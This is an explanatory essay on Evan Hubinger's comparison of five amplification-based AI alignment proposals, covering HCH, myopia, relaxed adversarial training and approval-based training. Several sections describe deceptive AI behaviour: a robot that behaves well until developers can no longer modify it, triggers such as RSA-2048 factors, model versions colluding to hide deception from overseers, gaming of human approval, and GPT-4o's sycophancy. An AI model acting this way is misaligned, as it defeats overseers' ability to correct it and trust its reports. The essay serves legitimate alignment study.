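# Hubinger's Evaluation of Five Amplification Proposals for Building Safe AI

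## How amplification works and the four questions asked of it

Amplification is a method for training an AI system on questions so hard that no one person could answer them or even grade the answers. A person works on a hard question with help from the current system. The system then learns from what the two produced together, and the process repeats with the improved system. The method comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. It is appealing there because human judgment might keep guiding a system whose work no one person could check.

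*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares amplification with rival approaches. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He posted the comparison on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, in May 2020 and turned it into a paper that December. Five of the eleven proposals, numbers 2, 3, 4, 10 and 11, build on amplification. The other six include one in which two systems debate each other before a human judge and one that confines a system to science and mathematics. All eleven would build advanced AI directly with the machine learning of the time, so the list excludes proposals such as a global agreement not to build it.

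Hubinger complained that the earlier literature mostly considered one proposal at a time, and focused mostly on whether the training objective was good rather than on whether training would produce a system that pursues it. He also cautioned that each proposal was presented in his own version, which its inventors might not endorse. According to his interview in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), he had worked at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, one of amplification's originators, and had spent more time thinking about amplification than about any other approach.

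### The training loop

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. In Go, a program can compute this signal by checking who won. For handwritten digits, a person can supply the correct label. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", which a person can neither do nor judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A developer could wait to see how such systems perform, but each data point would take ten years. Or the developer could reward something easy to measure, such as user-reported satisfaction, but the system might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

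Amplification requires people to be able to do two things, which OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, illustrates with the example of defending a computer network. A person must be able to break the task into smaller parts, in this case considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person must also be able to do the smallest parts unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

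Write H for the human and M for the model in training. Amp(M), the amplification operator, is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. In imitative amplification, the simplest version, developers repeatedly train M to give the answers that Amp(M) gives. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q from a large pool, say how to defend a particular network.
2. H puts a subquestion to M, reads the answer, and then puts further subquestions in the same way.
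3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. Training adjusts M so that, on seeing Q alone, it produces something close to A.
5. The adjusted M replaces the old one in step 2, and the next round begins.

At the start M's answers are noise, so H can answer only questions that need no help. M learns to copy those answers. H can then consult M to answer slightly harder questions, which M learns in turn, so M's training target is always slightly beyond what it can already do. The subquestions serve only to produce training data, one layer at a time. M has to produce in one step the answer that H reached in several, and as Christiano and colleagues point out, it may do so by a method quite unlike H's.

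H does not have to take part in every round either. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and that model generates most of the training data. Hubinger notes that M could sometimes take H's place, for instance when M is confident.

The 2018 experiments show that the loop can work without anyone supplying correct answers to the full questions. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a short hand-written program took the place of the human. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break a problem up, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems, but it used about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues state clearly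 that their experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real questions in this way.

### What the loop converges to

Suppose the first model, M0, perfectly imitates one person working alone, and H always asks exactly three subquestions. H with three calls to M0 then amounts to four people. The next model, M1, imitates that group, so H with three calls to M1 amounts to 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 people. After n rounds the model imitates (3^(n+1) − 1)/2 people, which is 121 for n = 4 and 88,573 for n = 10. Yet each training answer takes only one person's time, because M answers the three subquestions.

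This arithmetic assumes perfect imitation at every round. If each of the 121 contributions had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all of them would be right about 30 per cent of the time, although H might catch some errors. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their toy tasks. Amp(M) needed several correct subanswers at once, so it was slightly less accurate on problems one level deeper than M was on the level below.

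If the rounds continue indefinitely, training stops changing M only when M already gives the same answers as Amp(M), that is, when M = Amp(M). Such an M is called a fixed point of the operator. Substituting Amp(M) for the M on the right-hand side gives M = Amp(Amp(M)), in which a human consults humans who consult the model. Each further substitution adds another layer of humans above the model. If the substitutions never end, only humans remain, in an unbounded tree. Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

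The equation alone does not determine the answers. If H just repeated what M said, any M would satisfy it. The tree gives definite answers because its humans answer some questions by themselves, and the answers higher up depend on those.

HCH is also an idealisation that no real model will match. Hubinger says in a footnote that M becomes HCH only if it predicts perfectly on all possible inputs, which would take unlimited training data, model size and training time. But the idealisation gives people something definite to reason about. They can at least begin to argue about whether a vast tree of people would be safe, and whether it would be clever enough.

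### The four criteria

Hubinger put the same four questions to every proposal, two about safety and two about usefulness.

**Outer alignment** is the question of whether we would want a model that really pursued its training objective. High satisfaction ratings fail as an objective because a system that truly pursued them would flatter or threaten its users whenever that raised the score. Hubinger makes the question precise by calling an objective *outer aligned at optimum* when every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. The ratings objective fails this test too, since a model can score perfectly by manipulating its users.

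Because the definition uses the word "trying", a model with a perfect score may still make honest mistakes. The objective also has to cover everything a model does. Otherwise, a model that broke into the computer it ran on and then printed the right answer would also get a perfect score.

Hubinger asks whether an objective is aligned at optimum because a measure that tracks our wishes at moderate scores often stops tracking them when a stronger system optimizes it harder. An objective that is aligned at optimum cannot fail this way at a perfect score, but no model will reach one, and the objective can still fail at the lower scores that actual models get.

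**Inner alignment** is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Developers reward a model for reaching the door in a maze, and the door is red in every training maze. If the model is later put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the door or, just as skilfully, for the red objects, since both aims earn full reward in training. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger attributed the difficulty to the fact that the objective is part of the training procedure and is not given to the model. The procedure adjusts the model according to its behaviour on the training examples.

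The maze model goes wrong by accident, whereas a **deceptive model** behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. The developers want the robot in corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot gets five runs, the developers can modify it only during the first two, and it knows all this. If it goes to B in the first run, the developers correct it, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. The better the robot understands its situation, the better it therefore behaves during the first two runs.

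Such deception has three preconditions, according to the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The model's goal must extend beyond the next adjustment of its parameters. The model must understand, to some degree, that training selects for a particular objective and what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Hubinger and colleagues treat how likely these conditions are as a separate question.

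A **myopic model** would fail the first of them. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), which Hubinger posted under his forum name, describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it. Such an agent has nothing to gain from cooperating now in order to defect later. In amplification, H reads M's answers, so M's current answers affect what M will later have to imitate. A non-myopic model might therefore give H a blank answer, because a human who has received no help is easier to predict. A myopic model would match the present answer as closely as it could.

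Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on evhub's post that a short horizon alone is no protection. A system that looked only one second ahead would still consume the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half. The 2020 overview's definition avoids this objection, at least in theory, because under it a myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the output's consequences, however soon they come.

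The remaining two criteria are needed because safety is easy to achieve if nothing else is required. Hubinger observes that doing nothing is perfectly safe but leaves the world just as exposed to other people's AI. **Training competitiveness** is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. A laboratory one year ahead of its rivals could not if the method required two extra years of collecting human answers. **Performance competitiveness** is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI for. An honest system that could only do arithmetic would fail. A proposal can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other because, with most training methods, a bigger budget eventually stops producing a much better system.

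### The five proposals

The amplification proposals differ first in what M learns from. M may learn to imitate Amp(M)'s answers or, in approval-based amplification, to give the answers that Amp(M) rates highest. Its objective may also combine imitation with a part based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. When an objective has several parts, developers can anneal it, which means gradually changing the weights until one part determines the end result.

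All five proposals also use Amp(M) to watch for dangerous behaviour. In intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M at intervals. In relaxed adversarial training, M is trained throughout to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability that M will behave catastrophically. The last column of the table gives each proposal's limit, idealised in the same way as HCH, the limit of imitation.

| No. | Proposal | Training signal | Oversight | Limit |
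|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Closeness to Amp(M)'s answers | Inspection at intervals | HCH |
| 3 | Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Closeness to Amp(M)'s answers | Relaxed adversarial training | HCH |
| 4 | Approval-based amplification | Amp(M)'s approval of M's answers | Relaxed adversarial training | A tree of humans and approval-maximising models |
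| 10 | Amplification with an added reinforcement learning objective | Imitation, plus the reward Amp(M) earns in some environment | Relaxed adversarial training | HCH if annealed to imitation; if annealed to reward, whatever behaviour dominates in that environment |
| 11 | Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Imitation, plus how well Amp(M) predicts a separate agent and its environment; developers later discard the agent | Relaxed adversarial training, for M and for the agent | HCH if annealed to imitation, or if imitation keeps some weight and HCH can predict the agent and environment |

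## Imitating the amplified human, under two kinds of oversight

Proposals 2 and 3 use the same imitation signal and differ only in how Amp(M) monitors M for danger. Both have HCH as their limit if some perfect imitator of HCH can convince an amplified overseer that it is not catastrophic. Hubinger states this condition in a footnote. Without such an imitator, the penalty in proposal 3 would push M away from HCH. The same argument about outer alignment covers both proposals if the condition holds.

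### Whether a tree of humans is safe

Hubinger thinks imitation has the best claim to outer alignment because we know what a perfect imitator would be, whereas nobody knows what perfect play in a debate between two AI systems looks like. HCH consists only of humans, and developers can choose and instruct them, so all the optimization in the tree should come from people trying to answer the question. He wants to exclude memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because they are catchy and not because anyone judged them to be right. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he mentioned the further advantage that developers could leave it to the tree to work out what an AI should ultimately aim at.

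One reader answered that human society is also just a bunch of humans, yet it often does things no single intelligent person would decide to do. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) develops this objection in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined agents who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. They could do it by acting as the parts of a computer, each changing symbols according to a rule. But then none of them would understand the program they were running, and their good character would have no influence on what it did. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following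 written rules but doesn't know the language, so he could not use the room to order the meal he wanted.

Christiano, whose replies appear in the same document, agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argued instead from the premise that systems become misaligned only through particular kinds of optimization. He would start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was over whether people can split up difficult thinking in this way, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

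Hubinger himself answered that developers can tell the humans in the tree not to run programs they don't understand. It is unclear how far that instruction can be combined with security. A misleading argument or a threat might corrupt one human in the tree, who could then pass it on to others. One defence is to let each human see only messages too short to contain an attack. But people who see so little can do complicated work only by following fixed rules, which is the situation Yudkowsky described. Hubinger doubted that such a restricted tree could do very much. The humans in the tree he defends therefore read long messages, which leaves the tree exposed to this kind of attack.

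Safe instructions may also make HCH useless. Developers could make it perfectly safe by telling everyone to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so the claim that HCH is aligned means little without some stated level of ability. Hubinger accepted this point and said he meant that a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be misaligned. He repeated this in the comments on his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). He still defended HCH's safety there but did not expect it to be good enough, and he suggested moving to a stronger objective, in which the model outputs the hypothesis that scores highest when HCH's prior probability for it is multiplied by how well it explains the data.

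### What a perfect score leaves out

Other critics objected to judging an objective by its optimum at all. Hubinger's definition covers everything a model does, including breaking into its own computer. A practical training procedure compares only M's text with Amp(M)'s text, so it computes a different score from the one in the definition. One reader pointed out that the best strategy under almost any real training objective is arguably to tamper with the score. He thought optimal behaviour could be strange in ways that don't matter for the systems people will build.

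M learns to imitate by prediction, which raises a further dispute. Christiano argued that a very good predictor must consider many explanations of its data. In some of them, intelligent beings produced the data so that they could later insert well-timed errors and gain influence over our world. Hubinger counts this as a possible failure of outer alignment, but *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* argues that his definition already makes it a problem of inner alignment.

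Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, deny that a predictor would give the story much weight. The beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing. A predictor could model its data as coming directly from that range, which is a simpler explanation because it leaves out the beings.

Cohen and Hutter's main argument is more general. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, while an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well. They also answer an older argument of Yudkowsky's, that a good predictor needs an inner part to direct its attention, and that this part would seize control of the world to predict better. They reply that such a part has only ever affected the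 computation around it, so the simplest model of its own influence stops there and it would have no reason to look for effects outside.

This is a serious argument that imitation is safer than other kinds of training, but it applies less directly to amplification. After many rounds, M is trained to imitate a huge group whose behaviour nobody has observed, so the fact that no single human has done something is weaker evidence that M wouldn't do it. The argument also assumes that M imitates well, which is the assumption Yudkowsky mainly objected to.

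### Imperfect imitations

Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as the person. He thought this was the most interesting idea in Christiano's work, because it avoids a problem with ordinary training objectives. Suppose a developer asks for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but hard to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. An exact imitation of a human programmer would add nothing that the programmer would not have added.

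Yudkowsky worried about how fast this protection disappears as the imitation gets worse. Most of it would remain if the imitation were the same person with five fewer IQ points, but an imitation that was merely good enough that no human could tell the difference could have any flaw that humans can't detect. Imitating someone exactly is also harder than outperforming them. A machine can beat a Go master without being able to play moves that a scholar would mistake for his, and a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that a faithful imitator would have to be so capable that developers would first need some other way of making it safe. Later versions of M also imitate humans who consult earlier imitations, so the goodness of the original humans has to survive repeated copying.

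Christiano replied that he had never planned to rely on perfect imitation. He wanted an overseer smarter than the model, with enough insight into its thinking to spot harmful side effects. He also wanted separate methods to stop the model from failing catastrophically in unusual situations. An inexact imitation would then make plenty of mistakes without becoming dangerous. He wrote that he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him that either part was impossible.

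In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky predicted that imperfect imitations would kill everyone if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitative amplification. In the thread under evhub's 2021 post, he wrote that a model that merely looks like a good imitator is "clearly not a safe model to amplify". He thought it was probably not even safe to train, since its goal might just happen to produce similar behaviour. Even a model that truly wanted to imitate well might gather resources to imitate better. Cohen and Hutter infer safety from how closely the model resembles a human, whereas Hubinger wants to know why it does, and his proposals rely on oversight to find out.

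### Inspection at intervals

In proposal 2, Amp(M) inspects M every time developers replace the model that M is learning from. To check for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, it examines M's internal computations with transparency tools and tests M on inputs chosen to provoke such behaviour.

The overseer is a human with access to an earlier version of M. M's training targets come from a human with the same kind of access, so the overseer is at least as strong as anything M has learned to imitate. But M may become stronger than its targets, because learning to answer in one step may lead it to a better method. Hubinger considers this sort of compression necessary for the training to be competitive. The overseer may therefore not be stronger than M, and even if it is, a deceptive M might still escape detection if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

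Once M is deceptive, it may disguise its internal workings, so the overseer has to catch deception as soon as it appears. In 2019 Hubinger sketched a way to do this using saved versions of the model. Suppose an overseer built on a trusted version stays reliable for the next 1,000 training steps. Within that limit, it inspects the version saved halfway along, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the first sign of trouble, and so on. About ten inspections would locate the step where the problem began, provided the problem persists. Developers would then retrain from just before that step. The method depends on knowing how long an overseer stays reliable, and there is no established way to measure that.

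A reader of the 2020 comparison described how the inspections might fail all at once. Suppose the newest version of M notices that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human asks the previous version to help examine it. While thinking about the question, the previous version notices the same thing about itself and makes the same decision, so it helps the newest version hide the problem. Hubinger replied that a model which would become deceptive after a little more thought already has a defect, and the overseer would have to detect it in advance. He agreed that this could be quite difficult.

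### Training against predicted catastrophes

Proposal 3 applies oversight throughout training. To see why Hubinger wanted this, consider what a long record of good behaviour tells us. Suppose M has the same unknown probability p of behaving acceptably at every step, and all values of p are equally likely at the outset. After n clean training steps, the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. Averaging pᵐ over that density gives a probability of (n + 1)/(m + n + 1) that the next m steps in deployment, meaning real use, are all clean. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

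m/(m + n + 1).

The chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent for 1,000 deployment steps after 1,000,000 clean training steps, and about 50 per cent if there are as many deployment steps as clean training steps. If a catastrophe required two failures, the 0.1 per cent would fall to about one in a million.

A deceptive model breaks the assumption that p is the same in training and deployment. It might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factorised when Hubinger discussed the example in 2019. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but its overseers could not find them to write a test input. A simpler trigger might be the year in a document. If a deceptive model could not distinguish training from deployment, its best plan would be to misbehave at random. Hubinger calculated that the risk would then be m/(m +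 n), almost the same as before. So the danger comes mainly from the model's ability to tell training from deployment.

Ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them, cannot use an input that nobody can construct. Relaxed adversarial training needs only a description, such as "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger's 2019 penalty, which training tries to reduce along with the imitation error, is

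L(M) = P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy).

Here x is a situation that M meets in deployment, α is Amp(M)'s description of situations in which M is likely to behave unacceptably, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably in x. Amp(M) estimates both probabilities. If it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the described situation will arise and a 20 per cent chance that M will fail there, the penalty is their product, 0.0002. A one-in-a-million situation would produce a far smaller penalty even if M were certain to fail in it. The product understates the total risk when M would also fail in situations the description omits.

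This penalty is meant to steer M away from deception from the start, so that the overseer only has to judge models that are not yet trying to fool it. The overseer should also be suspicious by default, keeping the penalty high until M's workings are clear enough to rule out unacceptable behaviour. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that a capable model this transparent exists and that training can find it.

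The main risk is overfitting, in which M learns to pass the check without having the property the check is meant to detect. Training against an oversight signal can therefore teach a model to hide a problem instead of removing it. Hubinger thought this was solvable as long as M is not yet deceptive, and he preferred to solve it by checking for something simpler than deception.

### Checking for myopia

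In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger described how an overseer could exclude deceptive models without having to recognise deception. It could reject every model in a larger set that contains all the deceptive ones, provided it can easily tell whether a model belongs to that set. Airport security similarly bans large bottles of liquid instead of testing each one for explosives. His candidate for the larger set was models whose objectives extend beyond the current training episode. Myopic models, which lack such objectives, would pass the check, so the scheme works only if enough capable models are myopic.

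Yudkowsky doubted that they are. He gave the example of an AI that designs a microscopic machine meant to operate for days. He thought any system that produced such a design would have to reason about distant consequences, even if it were called myopic. Hubinger agreed, but thought the model would do this reasoning only to match the answer HCH would give, with no goal for what happened afterwards. Another participant, dxu, asked what would happen if the process that M imitates were itself deceptive. Hubinger said M would then copy the deception. Myopia therefore can't make up for an unsafe HCH, and Hubinger said developers must not imitate a deceptive process.

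As a proof of concept, he cited LCDT, a decision procedure under which an agent assumes its choices cannot influence other agents. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought LCDT removed the incentive to deceive but was probably too broken to be useful. Imitating HCH means simulating agents, and an LCDT agent would reason badly about the agents it simulated.

Alignment researcher Richard Ngo asked why a model that learns to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger conceded that imitation training alone would probably not produce the myopic goal he wanted. His 2021 post therefore proposes finding a myopic model early, before any model is capable of deception, and then making sure that each further training step keeps it myopic. The test for myopia would then never have to work on a model that was already deceptive.

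But no such test existed. In 2020, when a reader asked whether an algorithm could verify myopia or a person would have to judge it, Hubinger replied that nobody knew. He expected myopia to be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but said researchers still needed better transparency tools and better definitions. In 2021 he guessed that developing the test would be the hardest part of his plan.

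### Later evidence and Hubinger's later views

Developers now routinely use ordinary adversarial training, with mixed results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. Latent adversarial training comes closer to Hubinger's idea. It disturbs a model's internal activity directly, so developers can train against failures without finding inputs that cause them. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes the method more efficient by avoiding retraining all of a model's parameters. But this work deals mostly with outsiders who try to make a model misbehave, and it has no counterpart to an amplified overseer who estimates the chance of catastrophe.

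*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic memo, describes an experiment on auditing models for hidden objectives. The researchers trained a model on artificial documents about a fictional kind of AI that tries to please the system that scores it. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it acquired the others too. Hubinger hopes developers can use this effect to instill desirable traits that are hard to check by training ones that are easy to check. The myopia check also uses an easily checked property to secure one that is hard to check. But myopia was supposed to rule out deception by definition, whereas the link between traits was only observed in this experiment and might not hold in a more capable model.

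In 2020 Hubinger said that proposal 3 was "probably the one I'm most optimistic about". By late 2025 his worries had moved further from imitation. He put the chance that training on prediction alone would cause a catastrophic problem at 1–5 per cent, down from 5–10 per cent at the start of 2024, because such training had kept producing predictors rather than agents with goals of their own. He was most concerned about reinforcement learning on tasks that require influencing the world over long periods. In 2024 he had put the chance that it would cause a catastrophic problem at 20–25 per cent.

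This favours the training signal in proposals 2 and 3, though the models he had in mind learned from existing text rather than from an amplified human. He still wanted better tools for looking inside models and ways to oversee systems smarter than people. Imitative amplification and a test for myopia were no longer on his list of priorities.

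## Training for approval instead of imitation

Under imitation, H writes an answer with M's help and the next version of M learns to copy it. In Proposal 4, approval-based amplification, M writes the answer and H grades it with M's help. To grade a plan for defending a network, H might ask M whether the plan covers the routers, or which step is most likely to fail. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely.

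William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, gives the update for one standard method. (William_S is the forum name of William Saunders, an alignment researcher.) M samples an answer X, to which it had assigned the probability p(X). Amp(M) gives X a rating r(X), and training moves M's parameters in the direction

r(X) × ∇log p(X),

where ∇log p(X) is the direction that raises the probability of X fastest. Over many samples, answers with above-average ratings tend to become more likely and the rest less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on why H liked an answer.

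Each answer gets its whole reward at once, so training for approval is as compatible with a myopic model as training for imitation is. Proposal 4 also includes relaxed adversarial training, and Hubinger notes that H could give a single score that combines the approval rating and the estimate of catastrophe.

### Why the limit is not HCH

Suppose training works perfectly in every round. Then Mₙ, the model after round n, answers a question Q with

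Mₙ(Q) = the answer A that Amp(Mₙ₋₁) rates highest.

Amp(Mₙ₋₁) is a human consulting Mₙ₋₁, which gives the answers that a human consulting Mₙ₋₂ would rate highest, and so on for each earlier model. For example, M₃ maximises the approval of a human who consults M₂, and M₂ maximises the approval of a human who consults M₁.

Repeating such substitutions under imitation leaves only humans, but under approval each substitution reveals another human and leaves the maximising step in place. This produces a tree in which humans alternate with models, with the newest model at the top and the oldest at the bottom. M would not necessarily give the answers HCH likes best either, because the humans who rate M's answers get help from approval-maximising models, which HCH does not contain.

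Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee outer alignment for this tree. His case for HCH depends on people following instructions, but this tree also requires reasoning about many models, each maximising the approval of a different subtree. Developers can influence those models only through the ratings. Hubinger considered it extremely likely that human approval can be gamed, since people already game it all the time.

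Occasional misleading answers could add up across a tree. Suppose each approved answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of misleading the human, H, who never notices. A tree that uses 20 answers then contains at least one misleading answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 100 answers, the probability is over 99 per cent. One misleading answer does not necessarily spoil the final one, and real errors would not be independent, because a trick that works on H once will probably work again. Errors also accumulate under imitation, but approval training favours the errors that H fails to catch.

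The problem also gets worse as M gets better at finding answers that H likes. Suppose one possible answer in 1,000 is wrong but earns a higher rating than any correct answer. A model that compares 10 candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such an answer, while one that compares 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, raised this worry in a comment on Saunders's post. He asked whether M could instead use quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best-rated fraction of answers. If M chose from the top 10 per cent, it would pick a bad answer only 1 per cent of the time, however long it searched, but it would also usually miss the best answer.

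Saunders agreed that this was a problem, and thought imitation had it too. He hoped that Amp(M) could check each new candidate more carefully as the search went on, or could reject many good answers to keep out the bad ones. He presented both as ideas that still had to be worked out.

### Approval from real users

A commercial model has already gone wrong in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing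 it three days later.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet, and it followed the users' judgment over the testers'.

This is evidence about unaided approval, since the users rated replies without an assistant to point out flattery. An amplified human might well have noticed it. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed. Still, the trial that might have revealed the problem also measured approval, so it could miss much the same flaws as the reward. Proposal 4 has a similar weakness, because Amp(M) supplies both the rating and the estimate of catastrophe.

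### Rating closeness instead of quality

One proposed fix would make the limit HCH again. H first writes an answer, then reads M's answer and rates how close the two are. M can get a perfect rating only by matching H's answer, which is also the goal in imitation training.

Hubinger was sceptical, because H still has to read M's answer before rating it, and reading it could change how H thinks about the rating. Suppose H wrote that the servers are the network's weak point, and M argues persuasively that it is the routers. H might decide that this is what he had really meant and give M full marks. Having a program compare the two texts would avoid this problem, but then the scheme would just be imitative amplification. It would also lose the main advantage of approval, since an answer better than H's own would be marked down for being different.

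### The case against imitation

Christiano and Ought, a research nonprofit that ran experiments on how people break up hard questions, had both moved from imitation towards approval by the time Hubinger was defending imitation. One of Christiano's reasons was that exact imitation is difficult, which Yudkowsky had also stressed. If a robot copies a person's movements only approximately, there is no particular reason to expect it to pick up the glass the person picked up. Rewarding the robot for picking up the glass trains it directly for the result that matters.

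He thought amplification would make this problem worse. As the rounds continue, Amp(M) may produce answers that M doesn't have the capacity to reproduce. M must then approximate them, and getting as close as possible helps only if the measure of closeness is very good. A 50-step proof with one false step is almost identical to a correct proof, but it doesn't establish its conclusion. An approval signal could instead reward a simpler argument that M can manage.

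Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It might raise the difficulty until M stopped learning, then lower it and try teaching the task another way. He got no reply on this point. Simplifying the answers would give M something it could imitate, but someone would still have to judge which simplifications preserve what matters, and the proof example suggests that this is hard to automate.

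Christiano also saw little benefit in avoiding approval. The main reason to avoid it is that H may be unable to judge M's answers well enough to reward them, but he argued that H needs that kind of judgment anyway to stop M from failing catastrophically. Proposal 3 partly supports his argument, since it also relies on Amp(M)'s judgment of M. However, Hubinger hoped that the overseer in that proposal could check for one simple property such as myopia, whereas an approval signal has to be right about every kind of answer M might give.

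Saunders questioned whether the two methods differ as much as Hubinger supposed. The human M imitates can do anything, including searching through all possible answers and choosing the one Amp(M) rates highest. By copying a human who does this, M would learn to give the highest-rated answer, just as it would if trained for approval. With unlimited computation and perfect training, both methods would then produce the same answers.

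Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this hardly sounded like imitation. They argued that if the human searches only a little, for safety's sake, M should learn to do the same. Saunders answered that developers could try telling the human to limit the search, but it might be hard to do this without making the system much weaker, and nobody had worked out what a safe limited search looks like. In a later discussion he said he would use imitation wherever people can solve a problem without such a search, and approval only where they can't. He suspected that many problems would require approval, such as finding better ways to break up questions than people already use.

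I find that this leaves Hubinger's distinction standing but narrower.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The most familiar argument for training on approval is that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. Someone who can't solve a sudoku, for example, can still check a completed one. If this holds for the questions that matter, H's ratings carry more information than a measure of how far M's answer is from H's own. M could also offer ideas no human would have had, and H could pick out the good ones.

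Many important questions, unlike a sudoku, have no rules that settle whether an answer is right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such case, the judging of proposals for AI safety research. They had an AI model write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77 per cent of the time.

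The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the margin of error for each model was about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. In amplification, H consults M while judging, so biases like these could affect H's ratings.

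The researchers' own judgments were also unreliable. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgments they held with strong confidence after discussion, and selecting pairs with large score gaps raised it further. On questions like these, one person's approval would be a very noisy signal unless developers filtered it heavily.

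A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the study gave both people and models too few resources. He estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The study also did not test people assisted by a model, which is the arrangement in proposal 4. And it measured agreement between researchers, not whether the preferred research would have turned out better.

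Models do much better when they can check their ideas by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate fixed model wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computation as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison with TASTE is loose, because *TasteVal* tested a different skill and a newer model. But it suggests that the maxim about judging and producing is unreliable when there is no result to check a judgment against.

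### Deception and the value of short-sighted training

Hubinger saw both risks and benefits for inner alignment. H could still check that M is myopic. But training for approval directly rewards M for fooling H, which could make M more prone to deception and more likely to hide facts during oversight or develop internal workings that are hard to interpret. M also learns to give H useful information, which might make H a better overseer.

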